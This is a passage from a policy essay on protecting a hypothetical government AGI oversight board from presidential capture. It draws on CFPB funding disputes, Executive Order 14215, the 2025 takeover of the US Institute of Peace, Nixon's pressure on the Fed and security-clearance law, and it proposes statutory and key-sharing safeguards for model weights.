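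### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's share

In 2010, Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, a share of the Federal Reserve's earnings. Every quarter, the Fed must transfer to the CFPB "from the combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System" whatever amount the CFPB's director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. The statute exempts the money from apportionment, so the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) cannot release it slowly.

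Two lenders' associations argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding broke the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law". Seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024). Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a law is a valid appropriation if it identifies where the money comes from and what it is for. Congress need not fix the amount, and it had let the customs service and the post office fund themselves from what they collected.

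Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, warned in dissent that Congress could now let the executive take money from any source "until the end of time" (quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Upholds Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*). Congress's power of the purse is a democratic check, because an agency that needs money every year has to explain itself each time to people whom voters can remove.

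Supporters reply that Congress wrote the formula and can change it. It did so in July 2025, lowering the CFPB's cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent of a measure of the Fed's operating expenses, or from roughly $820 million a year to $450 million. All eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee have since backed a bill to restore the funding (Berry 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). A month later, the CFPB's own acting director urged the House to restrict it further (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency'*).

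The reply shows that Congress keeps control, but it understates how much a formula changes the politics. Opponents of an agency with an annual budget only have to block a bill, while opponents of a formula have to pass one, which the president can veto. Accepting this weaker check seems reasonable to protect a regulator with a budget of a few hundred million dollars. It is harder to defend for an AGI project that might cost hundreds of times as much and become more powerful than the government that funds it.

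### The director who stopped asking

The CFPB's funding formula protected it from Congress much better than from the President. The Fed has to pay, but only when the director asks, and since *Seila Law* the President has been able to choose and dismiss the director freely. On 7 February 2025 President Trump made Russell Vought, who also ran OMB, the acting director. The next day Vought asked the Fed for $0, saying that the CFPB could live on its reserves, which had been meant to protect the agency.

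In October Vought said in an interview that he was working to "close down the agency". By November its reserves were nearly gone, and he said he could not lawfully ask the Fed for more, citing a new opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Under that opinion, "combined earnings" meant profits, or revenue minus interest expenses, and the Fed had none. He asked Congress for the money instead, while government lawyers told a court they did not know whether Congress would provide it.

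The legal argument had some substance, whatever the motive. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) notes that an earlier House version of the law would have based the funding on the Fed's "total system expenses", and that Congress chose "combined earnings" instead. But the law on Reserve Bank dividends calls what remains after expenses "net earnings", so Congress knew how to refer to profits. The Fed also began running losses in 2022 and kept paying the CFPB.

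Three district judges rejected the argument. On 30 December 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson called it a "transparent attempt to starve" the agency (Fortune, 2025) and held that an earlier injunction required Vought to request funds. He did so on 9 January 2026, asking for $145 million for the quarter (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026).

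In March Judge Edward Davila ruled that the CFPB's director has no authority to decide what the Fed has earned. The government had argued that the case no longer mattered because the Fed was profitable again, citing a $118 million drop in the Fed's deferred asset, or about 0.05%. On the government's reading, a change that small could determine whether the CFPB had any money.

Judge Ann Aiken's ruling on 25 September went furthest. She held that "combined earnings" means gross revenue, that the director has a duty to request funds, and that refusing to do so violated the separation of powers (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *State of New York v. Vought*). The CFPB is receiving money for now, but it appealed Judge Davila's ruling in May (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB surprisingly appeals Judge Davila's funding decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026)), so a higher court may still disagree.

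Even so, the CFPB does much less than it used to. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and started one new enforcement case under its new priorities, when it used to start between 8 and 56 a year. Courts have blocked mass layoffs, but almost 40 per cent of the staff have retired or left voluntarily. Secure funding cannot make an unwilling director use it, and Davila's order leaves the director to decide how much the agency needs.

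To avoid the worst of these problems, the example board's statute should fix a sum in dollars, raise it with inflation, and require payment on a set date, whether or not the board requests it or holds reserves. It should also say who can sue if the money does not arrive, since a captured head will not sue. Davila let three nonprofits sue because they relied on mortgage and complaint data that the CFPB must publish. A secret AGI project would publish very little, so outsiders might struggle to show that they had lost anything. Board members who had not been paid would have a much easier case.

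### Paying for the project and paying for the board

Frontier AI costs far more than consumer protection. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $120 billion a year. OpenAI may not spend that much, but a state project trying to compete would have to consider spending on a similar scale.

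Most of the safer funding methods could not cover the cost of computing. A year of the CFPB's transfers at their old cap would pay for about six weeks of computing at OpenAI's 2024 rate of spending, or two and a half days at its planned rate. An endowment that paid out 4 per cent a year would need $175 billion to cover the 2024 rate and $3 trillion to cover the planned one. Fees would have to come mainly from private laboratories, which would object to financing a competitor. The project's own earnings might eventually be enough, but it would first need a model to sell.

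That leaves appropriations as the board's source of money, at least at first. Seven billion dollars is less than a third of NASA's annual budget, and $120 billion is nearly five times that budget. Congress could provide the higher sum if it treated the project like a major defence programme, but it would want to vote on the money regularly, and probably should for spending of that size.

A reserve would not change this much. If transfers stopped, $20 billion would last 34 months at the 2024 rate but only two months at the planned one. Growth shortens the time further. If spending starts at c dollars a year and doubles every year, a reserve of R lasts T years, where

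R = c(2ᵀ − 1)/ln 2

A reserve equal to one year of spending at the starting rate (R = c) would run out after about nine months (T ≈ 0.76).

Perhaps training should not continue after the money stops, but the board, its inspectors and the people who guard the model weights would need to stay, and they cost far less than training. If they cost $300 million a year, a reserve of $600 million would keep them for two years, and an endowment of $7.5 billion could pay for them indefinitely. Congress could therefore give the board secure funding while keeping regular control of the project's budget. The board's money should sit in an account at a Federal Reserve Bank, where the CFPB keeps its own, so that the Treasury could not refuse to pay it out.

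The statute could also bar the Treasury from releasing each quarter's money for the project until it had paid the board. Like a strict quorum rule, this would restrain only a president who wanted the project to continue. If the president wanted to shut the project down, the reserve would have to last until Congress or a court stepped in.

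## Closing the informal routes of presidential control

A board with secure funding and members protected from removal still operates within a government that the president runs. The White House may want to see its plans, the Justice Department may represent it in court, and prosecutors can investigate its members. Presidents have used such methods to steer commissions for decades, mostly without putting much in writing. In February 2025, President Trump wrote several of these methods into Executive Order 14215.

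### What the order requires

An executive order needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can withdraw it just as easily. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), begins with a statement of purpose. Section 2 exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks, a line much like the one the Supreme Court suggested in *Cook* sixteen months later. The next five sections contain the main instructions:

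- Section 3 requires commissions to send drafts of their significant regulations to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of OMB, before publishing them. OIRA can return a draft for more work.
- Section 4 has OMB set performance standards for the heads of commissions and report to the President on how well they meet them.
- Section 5 has OMB check commissions' spending against the President's priorities. Where the law allows, OMB may forbid them to spend money on a particular project.
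- Section 6 tells chairs to consult regularly with OMB and two White House policy councils, and to get OMB's clearance for their strategic plans. Every commission must also create a post for a White House liaison, which a political appointee fills.
- Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General binding on everyone who works in the executive branch. Nobody may take a contrary position for the United States in a regulation or a lawsuit without permission.

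Section 8 adds that the order applies only as far as the law allows and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Central review under section 3 would probably not cover the example board's main decisions, because approving a training run is not a regulation. Section 5 could do more harm, because OMB could bar the board from spending anything on tests of one particular model without changing its total budget. Under section 7, the Attorney General could declare that an update to an existing model is not a "training run", and the board's own lawyers could not argue otherwise in court. A judge would not have to accept that reading, but someone outside the executive branch would have to bring the case.

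Congress could exempt the board from all of this by name, since a statute overrides an executive order. After *Slaughter*, though, a president could dismiss a member who relied on the exemption. The exemption would still give members a legal reason to refuse an instruction, and the president would have to dismiss someone openly to overcome a refusal.

### How commissions responded

The commissions seem to have mostly complied. OMB issued guidance in April 2025 that covered the FTC, the SEC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and several others. On 22 May OIRA finished reviewing an FCC proposal about the bodies that certify radio equipment. OIRA had last reviewed an FCC rule in 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The 2025 review shows that the FCC followed the new procedure, but not whether OIRA changed the proposal.

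Sharon Block, a Harvard law professor and former acting head of OIRA, expected the procedure to work badly for commissions. She told Communications Daily that neither Congress nor the drafters of the 1993 order had planned for it (*Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome*, 2025). One difficulty is that a commission adopts a rule by voting on a text, so the members have to vote again if OIRA wants changes afterward. If OIRA wants changes before the vote, it will probably negotiate with whoever controls the draft, usually the chair.

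Democratic Party committees sued over section 7 of the order, fearing that the President would dictate the Federal Election Commission's reading of election law. A judge dismissed the case in June 2025 because the committees had not shown that the order had changed anything at the commission.

### Choosing the chair

A chair has one vote but often controls much of how the agency runs. Since a reorganisation in 1950, the FTC's chair has supervised the staff, distributed the work and overseen spending. President Trump named a new chair in January 2025, when Democrats still held three of the five seats. His choice therefore ran the agency from day to day before he had a majority on the commission.

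Congress could let the members elect their own chair, as the TVA's board members do. It could also reduce the chair's powers. On the example board, any two members might have the right to put a question on the agenda, order a test, or see any document the chair has seen. Reducing the chair's powers is probably safer, because an elected chair can also come under pressure.

### Leaving seats empty

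The table shows how long five of the commissions that lost their quorum in 2025 went without one, and what work stopped.

| Board | Period without a quorum | Work that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Board | January to December 2025, except for short periods when courts reinstated Gwynne Wilcox | Rulings on appeals in disputes between employers and workers |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | January to October 2025 | New guidance on discrimination law, and approval of some large lawsuits |
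| Merit Systems Protection Board | April to October 2025 | Final rulings on federal employees' appeals |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | From January 2025 into 2026 | New board investigations of counterterrorism programmes |
| Federal Election Commission | From May 2025 into 2026 | New investigations and formal advice to campaigns |

Dismissals caused the first four gaps. The election commission lost its quorum through one dismissal and two ordinary departures, so a president can get the same result partly by waiting for members to leave. Staff at most of these bodies kept working, but the gaps still helped some people and harmed others. For example, an employer that lost a case before one of the labour board's judges could put off complying by appealing to a board that was unable to rule.

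The privacy board is the most similar of the five to an AGI board, because it examines secret programmes that few outsiders can see. When it lacked a quorum, it could not open new investigations, while the agencies it oversees kept operating.

The Senate could confirm two or three alternates along with the original members, so that an alternate would take over as soon as a seat opened. The President would still have appointed the alternates, which should satisfy the Appointments Clause, though no court has tested such a scheme. It would help more against delays in filling seats than against a president prepared to dismiss the alternates too.

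### Lawyers and staff

In February 2025 the Justice Department told Congress that it would no longer defend the removal protections at the FTC, the labour board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. A dismissed commissioner therefore had to defend the FTC's statute herself. The example board needs its own lawyers, with authority to appear in every court, and its statute should say that they can advise the board without the Attorney General's approval. A president who can dismiss the members might still make them drop a case, so Congress could also authorise one of its chambers to defend the statute.

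Staff cuts are harder to block because many people may leave even while courts forbid layoffs, as they did at the CFPB. A statute could set a minimum number of model testers and let the board replace those who leave, even during a government-wide hiring freeze. But it cannot make experienced people stay at an agency whose head wants to close it, and an AGI project might depend on a few dozen testers whom private labs would gladly hire.

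### What Nixon's pressure on the Fed did

President Nixon believed that tight monetary policy had cost him the 1960 election, and in 1971 he wanted the Federal Reserve to help him win the next one. He was able to influence its chairman, Arthur Burns, a friend and former adviser, without dismissing him. White House tapes recorded Nixon warning that "war is going to be declared" if Burns did not cooperate. Burns wrote in his diary that the President would do anything to be re-elected.

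In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) tried to measure the effect of such pressure. He searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 of them and Clinton had six. In 92 per cent of cases the official was the Fed's chair, who has only one of the twelve votes on interest rates.

Presidents also call the Fed for advice in a recession, so a count of meetings does not measure political pressure. Drechsel therefore used a structural vector autoregression, a statistical model in which several quantities depend on one another's past values and the researcher adds assumptions to separate the causes of unexpected changes. His model included contacts with the Fed, short-term interest rates, prices, output, government spending and the deficit. He assumed that political pressure raises the number of contacts,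 lowers interest rates and raises prices at first. He also assumed that pressure explained more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all other causes combined.

On these assumptions, pressure that adds ten contacts in one quarter lowers interest rates by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4 per cent higher after several years. Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in the second half of 1971. Half that number, 17, would imply a rise in prices of 1.7 × 4, or about 7 per cent. Drechsel found little sign of any gain in output. Barro and Gordon's model would predict a similar result if people saw the pressure and expected inflation.

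The 7 per cent figure is rough. The model assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so the data show only how long the rise lasts. The estimate is also imprecise, since even the 68 per cent ranges exclude zero only at some horizons. Other things happened in 1971, including the end of the dollar's link to gold, but when Drechsel modelled a general inflationary shock in that year without the data on contacts, prices rose only briefly. Adding President Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave results similar to the original ones.

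Whether Burns gave in is also somewhat disputed. His diary contains no clear admission, and one historian of the Fed thinks he simply did not blame inflation on monetary policy. But his colleagues' votes suggest that he did give in. Before the 1972 election, 20 of 22 dissents on the Fed's rate-setting committee favoured tighter policy than Burns obtained, while afterwards 12 of 17 favoured easier policy. Together with the tapes, these votes are fairly strong evidence that pressure worked without any threat to his formal protection.

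A contact log would be an easy countermeasure. The example board's members could be required to record every conversation with the president, the president's staff or the project's director, and to publish the date and subject within a month. Nixon's schedules and Burns's diary, by contrast, became public too late to embarrass anyone. Disclosure has a drawback for a central bank, because Drechsel finds that publicly visible pressure affects prices more strongly. An AGI board would not have to worry about inflation expectations, though foreign governments might read the log closely.

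A log would not capture pressure that a president applies in public. Fed chairs' calendars show only nine contacts with President Trump in his first term and three with President Biden, but Trump made most of his demands in public. No statute could stop a president from criticising a board. Trump's public attacks in 2025 and 2026 do not seem to have got him the policy he wanted. The Fed raised interest rates in September 2026, four months after Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose, became chairman, though nobody can be sure what it would have done without the attacks.

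### The investigation of Jerome Powell

An investigation can put more pressure on a member than criticism, even if it finds nothing, because the member needs a lawyer and may fear prison. President Trump had long attacked Jerome Powell, the previous chairman, over interest rates. In 2025 Trump and some members of Congress raised the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters as an issue, and that July Powell asked the Fed's inspector general to examine it. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Fed had received grand jury subpoenas about his testimony on the renovation to a Senate committee.

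A judge threw out the subpoenas, and prosecutors dropped the case in April. They said they would wait for the inspector general's report before deciding whether to go further, according to ABC News' *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement* (2026). The report, dated 30 September, found bad management but no reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. Construction costs had risen from an estimated $921 million in 2020 to about $2 billion in 2024, and the Fed's board had never set a maximum price.

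The President asked Attorney General Todd Blanche to decide "what to do" about Powell. Brown (2026) reports in *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell* that Blanche announced on 2 October that the Justice Department would not reopen the criminal case, saying that poor oversight "isn't necessarily a crime". He did not rule out looking further into the project or acting on any new evidence, according to Reuters' *DOJ will not reopen criminal probe into Fed’s Powell, spokesperson says* (2026).

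The investigation seems to have kept the President from filling a seat on the board. Powell's term as chairman ended in May. Former chairmen almost always leave the board, but Powell stayed on as a governor, first because he wanted the investigation to be clearly over, and later because, he said, the administration's wider legal actions against the Fed left him "no choice". His term as governor lasts until January 2028. Because the President's appointees are one short of a majority, Powell's departure would have let the President appoint the deciding member.

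Another member might well have resigned in Powell's place. Powell was famous and near the end of his career, while the example board might include a young computer scientist with modest savings. Congress should not give members immunity, because one might really be selling secrets. It could pay their legal costs from the board's protected fund, provided they repay the money if convicted. It could also require a judge's approval before prosecutors demand records of the board's deliberations. The Fed's experience supports having an inspector whom the President does not appoint, because the Fed inspector's findings exposed real failings but also made the case hard to revive.

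### The FTC after *Slaughter*

The FTC is an early example of a commission whose members have no protection from removal. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI companies alter truthful outputs. The order allowed 90 days (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC missed the deadline by at least three months and published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, two days after *Slaughter*.

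Under the proposal, a company might commit a deceptive practice if it distorts its system's answers for ideological ends without telling users. A state law that requires such changes might then be invalid because it conflicts with federal law. The FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI law as an example in its announcement. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said public comments would help the agency form a policy that advances the President's goal of American dominance in AI. The vote was 2–0. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the rules in question.

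This was a new direction for the agency. Its earlier AI work mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Branch (2026) adds in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC has traditionally worked alongside state consumer laws, and that it concedes in the statement that the FTC Act does not expressly override them. Congress normally decides when federal law displaces state law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by making the commission judge which AI answers are accurate enough. EFF also warned that such a vague statement, issued at the President's direction, would help officials pressure AI companies informally.

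Branch sees the statement as one of the first visible effects of *Slaughter*. That may overstate the ruling's role, since the President ordered the statement six months earlier, after he had dismissed both Democrats. Ferguson may also simply agree with the President. The clearest effect of the dismissals is that they left nobody on the commission to write a dissent, which might have mentioned that Colorado had changed its law. Branch expects the incentives to apply under either party, so that a progressive president's FTC could use the same theory against state laws it considers too weak.

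### The defence of presidential direction

Executive Order 14215 defends presidential control because it makes the execution of federal law "unified and coherent" and because voters elect the President. The first reason has practical force, since several agencies often regulate the same companies, and a company can face contradictory rules if no one settles the agencies' disagreements. An AGI project would have a similar problem if its board approved a release while another department was trying to keep the same technology from leaving the country.

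The FTC's statement also partly supports the electoral argument. The President gave his instruction in a public order and the commission acknowledged it, so anyone who dislikes the result knows whom to blame. This is close to the open presidential direction of agencies that Kagan defended in 2001. But sections 4 to 7 of Executive Order 14215 do not require the White House to publish what it tells a commission. OMB could forbid spending on a project, or a liaison could pass on a request, without voters learning of it.

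A legislature that accepts the argument about elections could therefore require the president to communicate with the board publicly. The example board's statute might allow the president to ask for a decision or object to one, but only in a signed letter that the board publishes with its answer. If a letter contained military secrets, the board would send it to a legislative committee instead. In a secret project, this exception could cover many of the letters, and voters cannot hold a president responsible for instructions that only a few legislators have read.

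## Preparing for a forced takeover of the institution

Budget reviews, vacancies and investigations take months to weaken a board, but a forced takeover can take days. In March 2025, officials took physical control of the US Institute of Peace in three days, while its lawyer was still telling them that the President had no power over it. The Institute had many of the protections that a drafter might want for an AGI board.

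### What the Institute had

Congress founded the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 to study and teach ways of ending conflicts without violence. In *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell described how the Institute worked and how officials took it over, relying mostly on facts the government did not dispute.

The board of the United States Institute of Peace had fifteen voting members, no more than eight from one party. The President appointed twelve of them with the Senate's consent. The other three seats belonged to the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the president of the National Defense University. The President could dismiss an appointed member for a felony conviction, malfeasance, persistent neglect of duties or inability to do the work. Without such cause, he needed a recommendation from eight board members or from majorities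 of four congressional committees. The board chose the Institute's own president.

The Institute also sent its budget request directly to Congress, used private lawyers and a private payroll, and had an endowment of about $25 million. It owned its Washington headquarters, which it had built with $70 million in donations and $99 million from Congress.

### From dismissal to transfer in fifteen days

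On 19 February 2025 an executive order required the Institute and three other bodies to shrink to the legal minimum. The next day, officials told the Institute's president, the former ambassador George Moose, that this meant little more than a board, a president and some reports. The statute lists most of the Institute's work under the words "the Institute may", and the government later argued that it could ignore everything listed that way. (An AGI statute should say that the board "shall" test models.) Soon after the order, Moose learned that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting unit, was trying to find out which company guarded the building.

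- **Friday 14 March.** The White House emailed the appointed board members to dismiss them, without giving a reason. The three remaining members signed a resolution replacing Moose with Kenneth Jackson, an official at the US foreign aid agency. DOGE staff tried twice to enter the building, the second time with FBI agents, but the Institute turned them away.
- **Sunday 16 March.** Two FBI agents visited a security manager at home, where he was on medical leave. An agent told the chief security officer, Colin O'Brien, that he was under investigation for refusing entry. A senior federal prosecutor told the Institute's outside lawyer that he would investigate anyone who obstructed access to its computers. The Institute suspended its contract with its guards' employer, Inter-Con, fearing that officials would put pressure on the company.
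- **Monday 17 March.** DOGE officials threatened Inter-Con with the loss of all its government contracts, and its guards came to the building. Their badges no longer worked, but one of them had a key that the Institute had not yet collected. The guards went to the room where the Institute stored firearms. Moose and O'Brien locked down the building and called the city police to report a trespass. The police let Jackson and the DOGE officials in, then escorted Moose, O'Brien and the lawyer out.
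- **Wednesday 19 March.** DOGE gained access to the computer systems through the Institute's own IT staff, one of whom had driven from Georgia to help.
- **21 to 28 March.** Jackson dismissed six employees. A week later nearly all the others lost their jobs. The Institute had employed more than 400 people.
- **Saturday 29 March.** The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, took over the headquarters without paying for it. Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, whom two of the three remaining board members had put in Jackson's place, had signed the papers.

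### A victory that lasted 39 days

The Institute and five dismissed members sued on 18 March. Howell refused an emergency order the next day. Her reasons are in the court record reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*. She found the Institute's legal status too unclear to say who was likely to win, and the Institute's lawyers had not addressed *Myers* or *Humphrey's* in their written motion. Their authority to speak for the Institute also depended on whether the people who had hired them were still in office, which was the question in dispute.

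On 1 April Howell refused to freeze the Institute's remaining property. The headquarters had already gone, but more than $20 million of the endowment was still in bank accounts. By mid-May the plaintiffs believed this money had gone too, and they did not know where.

After hearing full arguments, Howell ruled for the Institute on 19 May. She held that it was part of the government but had no executive power, so the President had to follow the removal clause. The dismissals were therefore unlawful, and everything the new leaders had done, including the transfer of the building, was void. The D.C. Circuit suspended her ruling on 27 June, which AP described as putting the Institute back in the administration's hands. The full court left the suspension in place in July. In September it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, and in November 2025 it refused a request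 to protect the Institute's assets in the meantime.

More than a year later, the Institute was still in court and had asked a judge to stop the administration from permanently carving the President's name into the headquarters (Fayaz, 2026, *Another DC institution battles Trump over putting his name on building*). In November 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel considered the dismissal of members of two small boards in light of *Slaughter* (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The panel's decision may show how broadly the court reads *Slaughter*.

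### The government's legal case

The government argued that the Institute conducts foreign policy, which the Constitution entrusts mainly to the President. In *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), the D.C. Circuit suspended Howell's ruling and found this argument likely to succeed. The three judges had first agreed with Howell, under the test from the Amtrak cases, that the Institute was part of the government, even though Congress had called it a nonprofit corporation.

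The judges then relied on sworn statements from the Institute's own side. Its staff had brought Palestinians and Israelis together to discuss Gaza's recovery. The Philippine government had asked it to help discreetly with a ceasefire, and it had talked to the Armenian and Azerbaijani embassies about what a peace agreement would need. The judges counted even awarding grants and fellowships to foreigners as executive power, because the awards were meant to serve the national interest and the Institute could use the name of the United States. A president would struggle to run a coherent foreign policy if another federal body were pursuing its own. When President Reagan signed the 1984 law, he also stated that it did not restrict his constitutional power to remove board members.

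Howell gave Reagan's statement no legal weight. She thought the Institute could do its work only because it was independent, since some of the people it met abroad distrusted the US government. Private charities mediate in wars too, so mediation alone can hardly be executive power. But the Institute received public money, the President appointed its board, and it carried the country's name, so a foreign government might reasonably have taken its staff for American envoys.

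*Slaughter* has since removed one of Howell's two grounds, that *Humphrey's* would protect the board even if it had a little executive power. Her main ground survives in principle, because Congress may still protect bodies that have no executive power, and the Institute does not regulate anyone. Still, the government seems more likely to win now than it did in 2025. Its case would be even stronger against an AGI board whose project supplied models to the armed forces or shared them with allies.

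If the dismissals were lawful, the three remaining members were the whole board and could probably replace Moose. That would make much of what followed lawful too, though it would not excuse threatening a guard company with the loss of unrelated contracts.

### What the ruling could not restore

By mid-May the Institute had four or five employees at its headquarters and no active programmes. Howell found that money could not make up for losing experienced staff, or for the damage to the Institute's reputation if people abroad came to see it as an arm of the US government. Moose also suspected DOGE officials of putting financial records in bins marked for shredding, and a court order to stop destroying records cannot restore those already destroyed.

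Property is easier to return in theory, but the plaintiffs feared they would need separate lawsuits to recover the building and the money. Federal law bars preliminary injunctions that take land or buildings from the United States, so a body that loses its headquarters to another agency may have to wait for a final judgment to get it back. Meanwhile, the building became home to President Trump's Board of Peace, according to a Common Dreams opinion article, *The Twin Tragedies of the Donald J. Trump Institute of Peace* (2026).

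An AGI board would have more to lose in those first days, since no ruling could recall copied model weights.

### Why the Inter-American Foundation did better

The same executive order named two smaller bodies that make grants abroad, the Inter-American Foundation and the US African Development Foundation. Their boards had weaker statutory protection than the Institute's. Each board chooses a president to run the foundation, but neither foundation's statute limits the grounds on which the US President may dismiss board members.

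The White House used much the same method at both foundations. It dismissed the board, then named Pete Marocco, a State Department official, as an acting board member without the Senate's consent, and Marocco claimed to be the new head. Staff at the African foundation turned him away on 5 March 2025, but he returned the next day with US marshals and got in. The foundation's president, Ward Brehm, sued that day. A judge soon refused to keep an emergency order in place, but in July ruled in a related case that Marocco's appointment was probably unlawful.

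Sara Aviel, the president of the Inter-American Foundation, won an order on 4 April that let her return to work while her case continued. The Washington Times (2025) reported in June that the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the order. Three weeks later the same court suspended the ruling in the Institute's favor.

The difference seems to be who could lawfully replace the head. Even if the President could dismiss the Inter-American Foundation's whole board, he still needed a lawful board to dismiss Aviel, and the courts doubted that he could appoint one without the Senate. Shira Perlmutter has kept her job at the Copyright Office for a similar reason. At the Institute, three lawful board members already worked for the President. Congress had probably given them seats to keep the Institute in touch with the government, but those seats also let the President replace its head within a day.

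Protection for officials below the board may also last longer in court. In November 2026 an appeals court ruled that Kari Lake had unlawfully tried to dismiss the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster (Katz, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*).

### A sequence to plan against

The table shows the order in which the Institute lost control, counting from the dismissals on 14 March, and lists a possible safeguard for the example board at each stage.

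| Day | What officials gained | Safeguard for an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The right, as they saw it, to name a new head | Four votes from Senate-confirmed members to replace the director, with no votes for cabinet members |
| 3 | The building | Guards who work only for the project, and a rule for police when two people claim to be in charge |
| 5 | The computer systems | Keys that no single employee holds |
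| 7 to 14 | Control of the staff | A board vote and sixty days' notice before mass dismissals |
| 15 | Ownership of the building | A ban on transfers during a leadership dispute |
| By about 60 | The endowment, according to the plaintiffs | An account that pays only wages and legal costs during a dispute |

The Institute's guards worked for a company that needed other government contracts, so officials could threaten the company without acting against the Institute itself. The project should employ its guards directly and collect all their keys when they leave the job. But guards should never resist the police by force, and Moose and O'Brien were right to fear a violent standoff. A police officer at the door cannot settle a constitutional question and will probably side with whoever seems to speak for the President. Congress could instead instruct officers to seal the building until a judge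 decides, and to let people in only to protect life or guard the equipment.

An AGI project would most need to protect its computers. The Institute's experience suggests that one cooperative technician may be enough to let an intruder in. The project could encrypt its stored weights and divide the key among seven people so that any five can rebuild it. In the standard method, the key is the value at x = 0 of a random polynomial of degree four, and each person receives a different point on the curve. Any five people can combine their points to recover the key, but four learn nothing about it. If three people lose their points, nobody can decrypt the weights. The method also protects only stored copies, because the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the machines at that moment may be able to copy it. The project should therefore shut down running models when a leadership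 dispute begins.

Before any dispute begins, the board should also pay its lawyers and have them draft the court papers. Howell noted that the Institute's lawyers asked for an immediate temporary pause without arguing that she had the power to grant one. The government later objected that only the Institute's new leaders could authorise a lawsuit in its name. Former employees, partner organisations, a contractor and a donor brought a separate case, *Pippenger v. U.S. DOGE Service*, and Howell denied them temporary relief as well. The AGI statute should let any dismissed board member, the director or the head of security sue at once, both personally and on the project's behalf.

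Congress could go further and make the pause automatic, just as a bankruptcy filing immediately stops creditors from seizing a company's property. If a dismissed member or director sued within 48 hours, nobody could copy weights, start a training run, transfer property or dismiss staff in bulk for fourteen days. The President could still dismiss members and the director, so the rule would not conflict directly with *Slaughter*. The rule would also bind the board's side, which matters if the President acted because the director was stealing weights.

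A court might still object to a short pause, because the D.C. Circuit treated even a temporary loss of presidential control over the Institute as irreparable harm. But a short pause would be easier to defend than the long reinstatement Lisa Cook won. Officials prepared to threaten a guard company might ignore the pause, but they would need technicians to copy the weights, and the technicians would have a clear law to cite if they refused.

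## Limiting national-security overrides

Most protections for a board depend on someone outside the executive branch finding out what an official did and persuading a judge to stop it. A claim of national security makes both steps harder. The evidence may be secret, the President largely decides who may see it, and judges are reluctant to question the government's assessment of threats.

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) is the standard example of an unchecked national-security claim. Three widows of civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because the aircraft had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without any judge reading the report. When the Air Force declassified the report decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained almost nothing about the equipment.

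### Losing access without losing the seat

A president who cannot dismiss a board member may still be able to revoke the member's security clearance, the permission to see classified information. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his labourer's job at a submarine base because the Navy denied him a clearance, and he appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Court held that the merit board could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was justified. The majority based the President's authority over classified information on the role of commander-in-chief. Justice White wrote in dissent that Congress had already provided a hearing that would protect sensitive information.

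Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, notes that *Egan* began as a dispute about what Congress had intended, though officials now cite it to support broad and even unchecked presidential power. The majority said that courts are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*, courts have disagreed about whether they may hear claims that a clearance denial was unconstitutional, for example because it was discriminatory.

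A member of the example board who lost their security clearance would keep their seat and vote. Since the board's main power is to refuse, they could still vote no without reading the classified material. But they could not find a flaw in the test results, persuade colleagues or warn a congressional committee, and after a few months they might look merely obstructive.

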